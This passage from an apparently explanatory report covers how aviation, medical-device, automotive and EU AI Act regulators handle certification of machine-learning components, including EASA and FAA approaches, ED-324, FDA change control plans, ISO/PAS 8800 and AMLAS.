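EASA had hoped for an early approval. Dubois (2024), in *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*, reported from a conference in Toulouse that in 2025 the agency's framework would allow it to certify a system that assists a human operator. Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote that EASA had applied its concept papers to several manufacturers' projects, through special conditions and through certification review items, which are similar to the FAA's issue papers. They expected the first approvals by the end of 2025, but it is unclear whether any followed.

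Selection for a contest does not certify a product, though people can easily mistake the publicity for approval. In September 2026, Ryan reported that EASA had chosen ten finalists from 50 entries for a contest called the AI Olympics, including a cockpit tool that helps crews compare options.

The FAA had no draft aircraft certification policy open for comment when it updated *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* on 28 September 2026. There may still be final policy or agreements on individual projects. A US applicant should ask the agency directly and expect to negotiate an issue paper.

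ED-324 could bring the two approaches together if both regulators recognise it. EASA wants the standard in time for its own rulemaking, and wants it to cover both aircraft and air traffic management, keep its full technical scope, and reflect practices from a wide range of companies. The FAA wants more evaluation of the deployed component. Requiring a set of measurements on the complete constituent in its target hardware, with results for each important condition, could help satisfy the FAA without removing the process objectives.

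Until the agencies agree, Bezzecchi and colleagues recommend joint pilot projects and greater use of the existing safety agreement between the EU and the United States. They also advise companies to build modular components that can meet whichever side's requirement is stricter. Separate test campaigns would raise costs without necessarily adding evidence, since one well-designed set of tests on the flight computer could provide much of the evidence both agencies want.

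### Guidance outside aviation

Regulators and standards bodies in other fields pay more attention to the domain gap than to the platform gap. With medical devices, for example, a model trained on scans from one hospital may perform worse on another hospital's patients or scanners. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software covers representative data, performance testing and monitoring after release. The platform mostly falls under the general validation of device software.

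The FDA can also approve some changes in advance. Under its December 2024 guidance on predetermined change control plans, the manufacturer describes each planned change, how it will be made and tested, and its likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Aviation has no equivalent for learned components. Evans reports that Jean-Guillaume Durand of Joby Aviation wants a way to update trained models periodically without full recertification, and says that regulators and industry still have to define one.

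For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) supplements the standards on electronic faults and on hazards from systems that work as designed but perform inadequately. It addresses the domain gap through guidance on data and safety measures during operation. It also covers confidence in AI development frameworks and software tools, which matters for the platform gap because a faulty tool can change a model during conversion.

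AMLAS, a method that researchers at the University of York published in 2021, guides developers in building a safety argument for a learned component. Bezzecchi and colleagues list it among the influences on ED-324. The six stages of AMLAS are scoping, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. In the last stage, developers integrate the model into its target system and show that it still meets its safety requirements in operation. AMLAS therefore covers both gaps, but it treats the platform as part of integration and has nothing as detailed as EASA's twelve implementation objectives.

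Article 10(4) of the EU AI Act concerns only the domain gap and does not mention the computer that runs the model. Providers of high-risk systems must use data that take into account the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of intended use, as far as the system's purpose requires. For example, a system for reading road signs in Finland would need data that reflect snow and Finnish signs.

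The Act, as adopted in 2024, applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to high-risk uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in many regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. Providers should check the consolidated text to see which dates apply. Article 10(4) does not apply directly to certified aircraft equipment, because the Act leaves civil aviation to that sector's own rules. De Cacqueray and colleagues explain that EASA is working the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into those rules, so aviation developers will meet the duty on data through EASA.
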